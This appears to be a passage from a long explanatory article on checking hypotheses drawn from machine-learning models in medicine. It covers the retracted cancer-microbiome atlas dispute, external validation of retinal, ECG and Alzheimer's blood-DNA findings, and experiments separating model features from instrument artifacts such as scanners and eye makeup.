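### Human DNA counted as bacteria

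Poore and colleagues started with the reads that did not match the human reference genome. That reference was incomplete, so many of the remaining reads were human. They compared these reads with 59,974 microbial genomes, using software that looks for identical stretches of at least 31 DNA letters. Some of the microbial genomes were unfinished drafts that contained pieces of human DNA by mistake. The database did not include the human genome, so a human read could match one of these pieces and be counted as bacterial.

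Gihawi and colleagues downloaded the original reads for three cancers, removed more of the human DNA, and compared the remaining reads with a database of finished bacterial genomes and the human genome. In 156 bladder samples, the average count fell from 560,000 reads to 36 for *Streptococcus* and from 411,000 to 6 for *Mycobacterium*.

They tested their explanation on a single bladder tumour. The 2020 data listed 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads for it, but the new analysis found one. Like Poore and colleagues, they then took the reads that had not matched the older human reference. They compared these reads with the 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016. This produced more than 1.4 million matches, of which 98% also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the same database, matches fell to 10,792. Only the database had changed, so the missing human genome must have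 caused most of the false matches in this test.

Miscounted human DNA could also have helped the models tell cancers apart. After the original filtering, the average bladder cancer sample still contained about 1.4 million human reads, and the average breast cancer sample contained about 3.3 million.

### How identical zeros became a label

The second fault arose during normalisation, which was meant to remove differences between the centres that had sequenced the samples. In a simplified example, four tumours contain no reads from a virus. The software first replaces each zero with a small positive number, because zero has no logarithm, and all four tumours receive the value 3.00. Counts for most organisms run slightly high at centre 1 and low at centre 2, so the software then subtracts 0.02 from every value at centre 1 and adds 0.02 to every value at centre 2.

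| Cancer | Centre | Virus reads | After the logarithm | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Adrenal | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Bladder | 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Bladder | 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.02 |

A model that classifies every value below 3 as adrenal cancer is now always right. The software never received the diagnosis, but each centre handled only one type of cancer, so correcting for the centre also separates the values by cancer type.

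The real data contained similar marks. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any *Hepandensovirus* reads, and it had two. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. In reply to an early version of the criticism, Poore and colleagues said that a difference of 0.006 in these values was not significant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer point out that the models Poore and colleagues used can build a rule on a difference of any size.

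Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well models could identify cancer types from such marks alone. They took the normalised values for 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every original count was zero. Using the 2020 study's code, they trained a model on these values for each of 32 cancer types. The typical model found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly excluded 90% of the others. For 14 of the cancer types, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study.

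Held-out testing could not reveal this fault, because the normalisation had already marked the samples before anyone split them into training and test sets. A model that learned the marks from the training set would find them again in the test set. Researchers could see the problem only by comparing the normalised values with the raw counts, which they could do because Poore and colleagues had published both.

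### The defence

The original team defended both steps in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). To test normalisation, they compared models trained on raw and normalised counts separately within each of seven sequencing centres. The models had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar genera, so the team concluded that normalisation had not biased the data.

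This shows that the raw counts contained some information about cancer type, but not that the models trained on all the centres together were sound. In the simplified example, both tumours from centre 1 have the same value, so a test within that centre would detect no problem.

Austin and Korem, who had also contributed to the defence, made a more general argument in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025). They simulated 50 positive and 50 negative samples with one organism absent from all of them. They added 0.000001 to every value, divided by the sample's geometric mean (an average based on multiplication) and took the logarithm. The typical geometric mean was 0.018 in positive samples and 0.0009 in negative ones, so the absent organism received values of about

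ln(0.000001 / 0.018) = −9.8 and ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) = −6.8.

The two groups separated perfectly, although the calculation used no labels and no information from other samples. The column for the absent organism now reflected the sample's overall composition. The same calculation produced associations with cancer in three of the four real examples that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted. The exception was a virus in head and neck cancer.

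In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) responded for the critics that he did not object to the theory, but that it did not contradict the critics' results. He challenged Austin and Korem to replicate the link between kidney cancer and *Thiorhodospira*, a bacterium known only from a Siberian soda lake, though Austin and Korem had warned against reading any biological meaning into such associations.

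Austin and Korem are right that different values for identical zeros do not prove that the diagnosis leaked into the data. A model could make legitimate predictions from a sample's overall composition. But an explanation that ranks *Hepandensovirus* first still does not support a hypothesis about the virus. The explanation may be faithful to the model, which does use that column, but the column contains no evidence that the virus is in the tumour. Austin and Korem also left aside the miscounted human reads, which could change a sample's apparent composition.

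Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human DNA in only 583 of the database's 59,963 genomes, or about 1%. They attributed the lower counts in the reanalysis mainly to its use of a more complete human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020. When they removed all 145 genera with an affected genome, the models did about as well as before.

The 1% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the misplaced human DNA often consists of sequences that occur many times in the human genome, so a single copy in a bacterial genome can match hundreds of thousands of human reads. The team probably also missed some affected genomes. In a different database, the tool they had used found 114 contaminated genomes, while a more sensitive one they developed later found 229.

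Their strongest argument was that they still found differences between cancer types after repeating the analysis with better filtering and the critics' own method. *Nature* still retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024, and all its authors agreed. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

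More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. One of them, by Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, was about predicting cancer survival and drug response. They retracted it in *Retraction Note* after they could not reproduce their results with updated methods.

### What better processing could not repair

Ge and colleagues extended the reanalysis to all 5,734 whole genomes in the atlas. They excluded the RNA data, which made up most of the 2020 study, because any bacteria in those data are almost certainly contamination. The laboratories had selected RNA molecules with a long tail that bacterial RNA lacks. In the genomes that both studies covered, half of the earlier counts were at least 56 times too high.

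The new method still detected microbes that doctors already link to cancer. At least 50 of 64 cervical tumours had more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus (HPV), compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples. This is a useful positive control because it shows that the stricter processing had not deleted everything. Many of the other abundant organisms were probably contaminants, including baker's yeast, which is common in sequencing laboratories.

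Each side of the dispute had now produced a corrected version of the atlas data. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared the two versions across 24 cancer types. For about 20 types, the cancer's microbes in one version were more like those of the same cancer in the other version than those of different cancers. They conclude that the microbial signatures are biological and not artifacts of processing.

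The agreement is good evidence against an artifact that only one method creates. But both versions start from the same tubes of DNA, so any contamination in the tubes would appear in both. Both versions detected HPV well, but neither reliably identified the stomach cancer patients known to have *Helicobacter pylori* or the liver cancer patients known to have hepatitis B.

A further problem is that different sites supplied different cancers to the atlas. As a control, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, predicted cancer type within each centre that had submitted data, using only the label for the site that had supplied the tissue. The median AUC was 0.92. Even a perfect count of the microbes could therefore reflect how a site handled its samples. Sepich-Poore and colleagues compared samples within a sequencing centre, but this does not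 remove the association between site and cancer type, so their models' accuracy is weak evidence of a microbial signature. Separating the effects of site and cancer type would require samples of different cancers from the same site, which reprocessing cannot supply.

### How much microbial signal remains

Gihawi, Wood and colleagues therefore turned to data from 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer in the British 100,000 Genomes Project, where batches differed much less. Only the model for colorectal cancer did significantly better than always predicting the more common class. When it identified a sample as colorectal, it was right 95% of the time. Of 85 genera that distinguished colorectal tumours in the corrected atlas data, 69 also did so in the British data.

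The results for the other cancers are less clear-cut. The median AUC across all the models was 0.85, so many of them had found some information. For a rare cancer, though, a model can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the samples it picks out, and the median share of correct identifications was only 18%. The remaining information could come from real microbes or from small differences in how the samples were handled.

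In *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026) examined this background directly by sequencing laboratory mixtures of known amounts of human and microbial DNA. Despite sterile handling, skin microbes they had not added appeared in nearly all the mixtures, and also in blank tubes that started with no DNA. In a simulated sample of purely human DNA, filtering with the older human reference left 5 million human reads, while their new method left none.

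They then applied the method to 16,369 tumour genomes from the British project. Colorectal tumours had a median of 145 microbial reads per million, compared with 0.7 for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The organisms in the brain tumours largely matched those in blood and were mostly known contaminants. After Dohlman and colleagues removed organisms that were about equally common in every cancer, most cancer types were indistinguishable from the background. Tumours of the mouth and digestive tract still contained communities of bacteria, fungi and viruses.

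Strict filtering could erase a faint real signal. In Dohlman and colleagues' simulations, filtering removed about a fifth of the true microbial reads, but the pipeline still recovered and correctly identified a single pair of microbial reads among more than 300 million. Filtering alone is therefore unlikely to explain why so little remained in most cancers. The two British studies reached similar conclusions using different methods, but both drew on the same project, so their agreement is a better check on the processing than on the sample collection.

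## Testing the hypothesis in independently collected data

A better check on the sample collection would be to look for the same microbes in tumours from another project. Researchers can test any model-derived hypothesis by looking for the feature in an external cohort. This is data that other people gathered in another place or with other equipment, and that was not used to train the model.

### From an explanation to a claim that can fail

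Researchers first define the feature precisely enough for a stranger to recognise it, such as a bright patch on the iris at least half a millimetre wide. Next they find a way to measure it without the model, using a ruler, a formula or raters who do not know the diagnosis. Before looking at the new data, they commit in writing to the measurement, the outcome, the variables they will adjust for and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Then they run the test on data gathered elsewhere.

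If the researchers used the model to make the measurements, they would learn only that its score still predicts the outcome. They could also easily get a positive result by chance if they didn't fix the analysis in advance. Someone who tests 100 measurements unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% threshold can expect about five to appear statistically significant.

A good result in new data may mean that the model transfers or that the feature named in the explanation does, and the two are easily confused. Suppose the eye classifier uses both the patch and the wrinkles around the eye, which reveal age. At another hospital it might reach an AUC of 0.80 from the wrinkles alone, which would be no evidence about the patch. Conversely, a new camera may make the classifier less accurate while the patch, measured with a ruler, still distinguishes the sick patients. Keeping hospitals separate between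 training and test data, as Howard and colleagues did with tumour slides, tests only whether the model transfers.

### Sex differences in the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's, which ophthalmologists cannot normally do from a photograph. They studied visualisations of what the network used and formed 14 hypotheses about how the retinas differ. They then measured the 14 features in a separate set of images, and nine differed significantly between the sexes. Five of those nine also differed significantly in another new set. Men's retinal blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in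 men.

If all 14 hypotheses had been false, chance would have produced about 0.7 significant differences in the first round of measurement, so nine is far too many to attribute to chance alone. Four of the nine failed the retest, though some of those four differences may be real but small. Without the retest, all nine would have looked like discoveries.

Delavari and colleagues also taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had guessed patients' sex no better than chance before training and improved significantly afterward, so people can see the features too. The features could still be artifacts of exposure, which affects both how dark the retina looks and how many fine vessels show up. But clinics rarely choose a camera by the patient's sex, so such an artifact is less likely here than in a study of a disease. Pigmentation could also explain the darker area, and the panel convened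 by Lang and colleagues suspected it of causing a different sex difference in the retina.

### Faces and judges' decisions

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan used mug shots from a county in North Carolina to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. A network given only the photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. A generator then produced pairs of similar faces with different predicted chances of jail. Ordinary people said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked and, in a later round, in how full the face was.

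Other people rated real mug shots for grooming and facial fullness, so these measurements did not depend on the network. Judges were less likely to jail defendants with higher ratings on either feature, and demographic facts such as race did not explain the association.

The mug shots all came from one county, so the result may not hold for judges elsewhere. The result also doesn't show whether the face itself influences the judge. A person arrested after a fight may look dishevelled in the photograph, and the judge may be responding to the fight rather than to the person's appearance.

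### A slurred wave in the electrocardiogram

*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (Obermeyer and four colleagues, 2026) combined a very large dataset with tests in other countries. *Nature* published the referees' objections and the replies with the paper, so readers can see which alternative explanations the authors had to address.

An implanted defibrillator can stop the abnormal heart rhythms (arrhythmias) that cause most of these deaths, but doctors struggle to decide who needs one. They rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement called the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Congress in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025) that two-thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire, while hundreds of thousands of people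 die each year without one.

His team used electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, they linked more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 Swedish patients to death certificates. Only about 0.5% of the ECGs were followed by a sudden cardiac death within a year. Because there were so few deaths to learn from, the researchers also trained the network on related tasks, such as predicting a low ejection fraction and distinguishing sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths.

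They then built a generator to show what the network had learned. Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG* describes how it works. The generator first learns to draw realistic heartbeats. The risk network then scores a heartbeat and indicates which small change would raise the score, and the generator makes that change. Repeating this thousands of times produces a film in which a low-risk heartbeat gradually becomes a high-risk one.

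Cardiologists already knew some of the changes, such as a leftward shift in the heart's electrical axis, but one was new. Each heartbeat on an ECG has a tall spike, the R wave, which appears as electricity spreads through the heart's lower chambers. In aVL, one of the 12 views an ECG provides, the spike normally drops steeply, dips below the baseline and returns. In the high-risk version, it dropped slowly and never dipped below the baseline.

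### The model in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan

The team had locked away 40% of the Swedish data at the start. During peer review they reported results from a network trained on 30% of the patients and tested on another 30%. They told the editor that they would retrain it on both groups, freeze it and reproduce the main results on the locked data. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published figures.

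| Data | Outcome | AUC during review | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death on the death certificate | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| United States | Dangerous arrhythmia in the medical record | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | Cardiac arrest caused by an arrhythmia | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The locked data keep researchers from adjusting a model until it does well on the test set, but they don't rule out artifacts of collection, because they come from the same Swedish region. The American and Taiwanese data are a better check on those artifacts, and the researchers did not retrain the network for either country. The American data cover almost 140,000 patients, according to *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* (Dockrill, 2026). The Taiwanese data contained 4,107 records, of which only about 67 were cases.

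One referee objected that the three datasets measure different things in different kinds of patients, and suggested moving the foreign results to the supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer and his colleagues added warnings but kept the results in the main text. They argued that every definition of sudden cardiac death has flaws, and that a model that predicts it under several definitions is less likely to depend on the flaws of one.

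This is a good argument as far as death certificates are concerned. Whoever completes a certificate decides whether to call a death sudden and cardiac, perhaps knowing that the patient had heart trouble. A sign of known heart disease could then predict both the death and the wording on the certificate. In an interview with touchCARDIO, a member of another research team said that the specific code the team used to find sudden cardiac deaths in death records misses most cases. The American and Taiwanese outcomes do not depend on Swedish certificates, so the wording of those certificates cannot explain the model's success in the American and Taiwanese data.

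The American outcome is also imperfect, because an arrhythmia is recorded only if someone is monitoring the heart when it happens. The referee asked why the network predicted recorded arrhythmias better in the United States than in Sweden, where its AUC for that outcome was only 0.743. The authors showed that predicted risk varied much more among the American patients, which makes them easier to rank. They also suggested that American hospitals record more arrhythmias because insurers pay more when one is present. They could not check how often Swedish doctors monitored patients, because the records showed only a few portable monitors.

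The authors point out that fuller recording makes the American labels more accurate, but it could also inflate the AUC. If doctors monitor patients more closely when their ECGs look abnormal, the ECG will predict recorded arrhythmias even among patients who have the same number of arrhythmias.

The other referee noticed that recorded arrhythmias made up a shrinking share of the events among the Swedish patients at highest risk. This could mean the network was picking out people who would die of something a defibrillator cannot treat. The authors replied that the most dangerous arrhythmias may kill before anyone records them. In a simulation, they found that about 10% less testing among the riskiest tenth of patients would produce the same pattern. This shows that their explanation is possible, and they agreed to mention both explanations in the paper.

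The researchers had already run a control that provides better evidence. When they applied the network to cardiac arrests not caused by an arrhythmia, its AUC fell to 0.585. A network that had only learned to recognise very sick people should have predicted those arrests about as well as the others.

Patients with high-risk ECGs who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die of sudden cardiac death than expected. Dockrill notes that this result is observational, and the authors acknowledge a selection effect because doctors choose who receives a defibrillator. As a check, they applied the same method to patients with a low ejection fraction and got an estimate close to the benefit found in randomised trials. This supports the method but doesn't test whether the slurred wave matters.

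### Testing the waveform without the network

A referee asked how much of the network's performance came from aVL. The authors used two measurements that anyone can calculate from an ECG. The first difference is the change in voltage from one moment to the next, and the second difference is the change in the first difference. A wave that falls from 1.0 to 0.4 in one step has a first difference of size 0.6, while a slurred wave that falls from 1.0 to only 0.8 has a first difference of size 0.2. The figures below come from the Swedish data used during review.

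| Information used | AUC | Sudden cardiac death within a year, riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| A network given only aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| The network given all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The measurements do predict death, and the riskiest group has about three times the average rate of 0.5%. But they capture only a small part of what the network uses, even within aVL. The authors say they highlight the waveform as a source of hypotheses about the heart, not for its predictive power. Reports that quote the network's AUC next to a description of the slur can easily give the impression that the slur accounts for that AUC.

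The results also changed the hypothesis. The slur was most visible in aVL, but the same measurements worked about as well in most other leads, and slightly better in some. The authors had not expected this, and now suggest that the waveform reflects a process spread throughout the heart muscle. Some agreement between leads is unavoidable, because a machine calculates aVL and five other leads from the same three electrodes. But the measurements also worked in several of the chest leads, which have their own electrodes.

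The slur could be just a by-product of a known condition, a block in one branch of the heart's wiring, which shifts the electrical axis to the left and can also remove the dip after the R wave. The analysis therefore adjusted for the axis, along with the heart rate and the standard intervals of the ECG. In aVL, a first difference one standard deviation smaller was still associated with a risk of sudden cardiac death about 0.1 percentage points higher. That is similar to the effect of the axis itself, and fairly large compared with an average risk of 0.5%.

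The second difference gave weaker support. After the same adjustments, the second difference in aVL still predicted recorded arrhythmias, but its association with sudden cardiac death was indistinguishable from zero. In three other leads (aVR, II and V3), larger second differences were associated with more deaths, contrary to what slurring would suggest, and this association was strongest in aVR.

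Dockrill describes the waveform as an independent predictor, which in the analysis that the referees saw means independent of other ECG measurements. The listed adjustments do not include age, sex or diagnosed heart disease. Age is the most obvious concern, since older people are more likely to die suddenly and their ECGs differ from younger people's. Comparing people of the same age and sex would show how much of the association remains.

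These tests used Swedish patients, while the AUCs from the United States and Taiwan measure the performance of the whole network. The evidence that the model transfers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the waveform does. The team has not released the network's weights because of uncertainty about European privacy law, but other researchers could test the waveform outside Sweden without them. They would need only ECGs, the patients' outcomes and the formula for the two differences.

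Earlier research gives reason for caution. Cardiologists had already identified a different slur, also at the end of the main spike, without using a model. It was more common in people with a dangerous arrhythmia of unknown cause. But Pargaonkar, Perez and colleagues (2015) report in *Long-Term Prognosis of Early Repolarization With J-Wave and QRS Slur Patterns* that its ability to predict cardiovascular death varied across studies.

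### Other heart disease and the choice of patients

One referee asked whether the authors had compared rates of heart failure and heart attacks between the high-risk and low-risk groups. The authors responded with survival curves for patients with low, normal and unknown ejection fractions. They also reported that the network's AUC was about 0.74 both in patients with a low ejection fraction and in those with a higher one, and 0.76 in people who had recently had a heart attack. The network therefore does more than recognise weak hearts, but these comparisons do not show whether the slur itself is a sign of some other heart disease.

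Neither referee asked who gets an ECG. Everyone in the Swedish data had one because someone decided to record it, perhaps for a routine check or for chest pain. The authors discuss a similar choice with ultrasounds. They explain that patients without one were healthier on average because doctors are fairly good at recognising risk and order the ultrasound for the people who worry them. If doctors order ECGs in the same way, the association between the slur and death could differ in the general population, which matters if the aim is to screen people who feel well.

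The setting could also affect the recording. ECG machines smooth the trace to remove electrical noise, and stronger smoothing makes steep slopes gentler. If staff use heavy smoothing more often for very ill patients, who move or shiver, a slurred wave could partly reflect the filter. Smoothing affects every lead, which would also fit the finding that most leads carry the signal. This is only a possibility, and smoothing would not shift the heart's electrical axis. Researchers could test it by repeating the analysis on ECGs from the same type of machine with the same filter setting.

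The researchers favor fibrosis as the explanation, a scarring of the heart muscle that can disrupt electrical signals. Scientific American reports that magnetic resonance scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread fibrosis, but that Obermeyer considers the link preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who was not involved, said that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.

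A follow-up study may improve the outcome data. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) describes a plan to offer patients with high-risk ECGs a patch that monitors the heart continuously, which would catch arrhythmias that an ordinary record misses. The researchers would also have to monitor people with low-risk ECGs to show that the high-risk patients have more arrhythmias.

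Obermeyer has interests in this field. He told Congress that he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that assembles medical data for AI development, and Nightingale Open Science, a non-profit. Nightingale hosts the Taiwanese data, according to the authors' reply to the referees. Anyone can therefore check that part of the work, but a test by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

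Goodfire tested its named feature in another cohort, a step that is missing for the slurred wave. Prima Mente, the company that built the Alzheimer's model, had trained the disease classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. After finding that the model relied on the length of DNA fragments, the researchers built a much simpler model using only length measurements.

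They calculated seven measures, such as average fragment length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidates for 81 people, far more than such a small group can support. To find stable ones, they drew 100 random resamples of the training data, repeated the selection in each, and kept the 11 candidates that were selected at least 90 times. They then tested the simple model on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, and did the same for two kinds of biomarker from earlier research.

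| Information used | AUC in OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The two established kinds of biomarker did hardly better than guessing, although they had looked useful in earlier studies. Fragment length did better, and its interval excludes 0.5, but the intervals overlap widely. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.08. Twenty-five people are too few to establish that fragment length transfers better than methylation, or that combining the three improves on fragment length alone.

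Goodfire also applied its final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease and obtained an AUC of 0.51, which is close to chance. The company suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The same result would be expected if the classifier had learned an artifact of how researchers collected the Alzheimer's samples, because the Parkinson's data would not contain that artifact.

Blood handling is the most worrying artifact because Berman and colleagues found that blood cells release long DNA fragments while a tube sits unprocessed. The features in Goodfire's simple model often measured the share of fragments shorter than about 147 DNA letters. Berman and colleagues linked short fragments to inflammation rather than delay, which is some evidence that the difference comes from the patients' bodies. But a delay can still lower the share of short fragments by adding long ones. If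 20 of 100 fragments are short and blood cells release 25 more long ones, the share falls from 20% to 16%.

Goodfire tried to reduce differences between batches by replacing each region's raw value with its rank within that person. The ranks stay the same if a delay adds ten letters to the average length in every region, but change if it affects some regions more than others. The patients and controls in the training data were similar in age and sex, but Goodfire reports no comparison of how long their blood had waited. Its analysis therefore does not rule out handling as an explanation.

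Both companies have an interest in the result. Prima Mente developed the model, and Goodfire used the study to demonstrate its interpretability platform. They describe the work as an early proof of concept and say tests in larger cohorts are under way.

### When two cohorts share an artifact

Both groups of Alzheimer's patients have a connection with Oxford, since OPTIMA stands for the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. Goodfire says that the groups differed in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in how the samples were collected and sequenced, but the studies may still have shared some procedures. For example, if a memory clinic in each study sent patients' blood to the laboratory by courier, while healthy volunteers gave theirs in the laboratory's building, fragment length would predict Alzheimer's in both studies even if the disease had no effect on DNA.

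Data from a distant country may still reflect the same collection practices. Scientific American takes the results from the United States and Taiwan as a sign that the heart model had not learned a quirk of Swedish equipment. That is reasonable for quirks found only in Sweden, but hospitals around the world buy machines from the same manufacturers and have similar reasons for recording an ECG at the bedside. A practice such as heavier smoothing for very ill patients could therefore exist in all three countries.

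A useful external cohort therefore has to differ from the original in the respect researchers suspect. The most informative one would reverse the suspected artifact. If patients' blood sat longer than controls' in the original study, researchers could look for a cohort where the controls' blood sat longer. The difference in fragment length should then change direction if the delay caused it, but not if Alzheimer's did.

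## Physical experiments on the feature and on the instrument

Researchers may never find a cohort in which healthy people's blood sat longer before processing than patients' blood, but they can create a similar contrast. They could split each person's blood between two tubes and process one immediately and the other a day later. Because both tubes come from the same person, a consistent difference in fragment length between them must come from the delay.

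That experiment changes the handling or the instrument while keeping the same specimen. The complementary experiment changes the specimen instead, for example by photographing a patient before and after treatment with the same camera.

### Testing the eyeliner

The classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave higher scores when the eyeliner looked thicker. To test this on real people, researchers could photograph a woman wearing eyeliner, ask her to remove it, and photograph her again in the same light. Her haemoglobin would not change in those few minutes. The researchers could then photograph her bare eyes with a different camera.

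| After removing the eyeliner | After changing the camera | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same | The classifier uses the eyeliner, and the choice between these cameras doesn't matter |
| Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes | The classifier uses something that differs between the cameras |
| Prediction changes | Prediction changes | The classifier uses the eyeliner and also something that differs between the cameras |
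| Prediction stays the same | Prediction stays the same | The classifier relies on something else, which could be the tissue or a sign of age or sex |

Two photographs of the same bare eye will also get slightly different scores, so the researchers would need repeat photographs to know how large a change in score must be to exceed that variation.

These comparisons show which features the classifier uses, but not whether the disease causes them. To test that, researchers have to change the disease and see whether the feature changes too. They could photograph people with anaemia before and after treatment restores their haemoglobin, using the same camera and no makeup. If the pale conjunctiva is a real sign of anaemia, it should redden as haemoglobin rises. If it stays equally pale after haemoglobin recovers, low haemoglobin was probably not causing the paleness.

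Nobody appears to have published the eyeliner test for the haemoglobin classifier. The closest work concerns networks that predict gender from infrared photographs of the iris. Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017), in *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, found visible makeup in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. A simple cut-off on average brightness separated men from women with makeup more than 60% of the time, but it separated men from women without makeup no better than chance.

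In *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018) assembled 6,240 images of 2,005 people, including 143 women photographed both with and without eye makeup. They trained the same network on different groups and always tested it on a mixture of men, women with makeup and women without.

| Women in the training images | Accuracy, whole eye region | Accuracy, iris only |
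|---|---|---|
| With and without makeup | 80.8% | 63.4% |
| With makeup only | 77.5% | 61.6% |
| Without makeup only | 69.0% | 56.3% |

The networks trained without photographs of makeup did worst, which suggests that the others used makeup in their predictions. But this compares different networks, and Kuehlkamp and Bowyer did not report how much a single network's prediction changed when one of the 143 women wore makeup.

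Photographs for that comparison already exist in West Virginia University's *Makeup Dataset*, which has two shots of most subjects before they put on makeup and two afterwards, in fairly constant lighting. The makeup is mainly around the eyes. Comparing the two shots from before, or the two from after, would show how much a prediction varies when the makeup hasn't changed. These are pictures of whole faces, though, so a haemoglobin classifier trained on close-ups from an eye clinic might not work on them. New photographs taken with the clinic's own camera would be a fairer test.

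### The same slide on several scanners

Tissue slides suit the experiment on the instrument well because several scanners can image the same slide without changing it. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned breast tumour slides from 384 patients at one hospital in Stockholm, using the same five machines for each slide. They computed embeddings of the 1,920 scans with 13 pathology foundation models and a network trained on everyday pictures. They then trained classifiers on embeddings of slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas to predict tumour grade and routine markers, and tested them on the embeddings of their own scans.

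The AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the embeddings and the calibration changed. Calibration is how well a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance. Suppose two patients with high-grade tumours score 0.70 and 0.55 on one scanner, and two with low-grade tumours score 0.45 and 0.20. If a second scanner lowers every score by 0.15, the order is unchanged and the AUC is 1 on both scanners. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier detects both high-grade tumours on the first scanner and only one on the second.

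The scanner can therefore have an effect even when the AUC is stable. If a study had scanned most of its high-grade tumours on the first machine and most of the others on the second, the shift of 0.15 would have looked like a difference between the tumours. Thiringer and colleagues found no model that was reliably unaffected by the scanner, and newer or larger models were not consistently better.

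Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, measured how much predictions for the same specimen varied between scanners. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and predicted from each scan whether the tumour had a mutation in the gene EGFR. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its six scores by the absolute value of their average, and then averaged the results across specimens. A value of 0 means the scanner made no difference to the scores.

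They also trained an extra layer to remove the scanner's influence. Training brought together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and pushed apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. The table shows results for 224 specimens kept out of training.

| Foundation model | Variation between scanners | Variation with the extra training | AUC | AUC with the extra training |
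|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

The AUC did not fall for any of the five, so the classifiers did not need the scanner's signature to predict the mutation. Judging by eye can be misleading. In a two-dimensional plot of UNI's embeddings, the scans did not seem to cluster by scanner, yet UNI's predictions varied about as much as those of the other models.

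The measure of variation exaggerates some differences because Carloni and colleagues applied it to raw scores, which can be positive or negative. If a specimen scores −0.1 on one scanner and 0.3 on another, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the average is 0.1, so the variation is 2, although the corresponding probabilities are 48% and 57%. Scores of 3.9 and 4.3 are just as far apart but give a variation of only 0.05. The figures are useful for comparing a model before and after the extra training, but a value of 0.4 does not mean the probability of a mutation changed by 40%.

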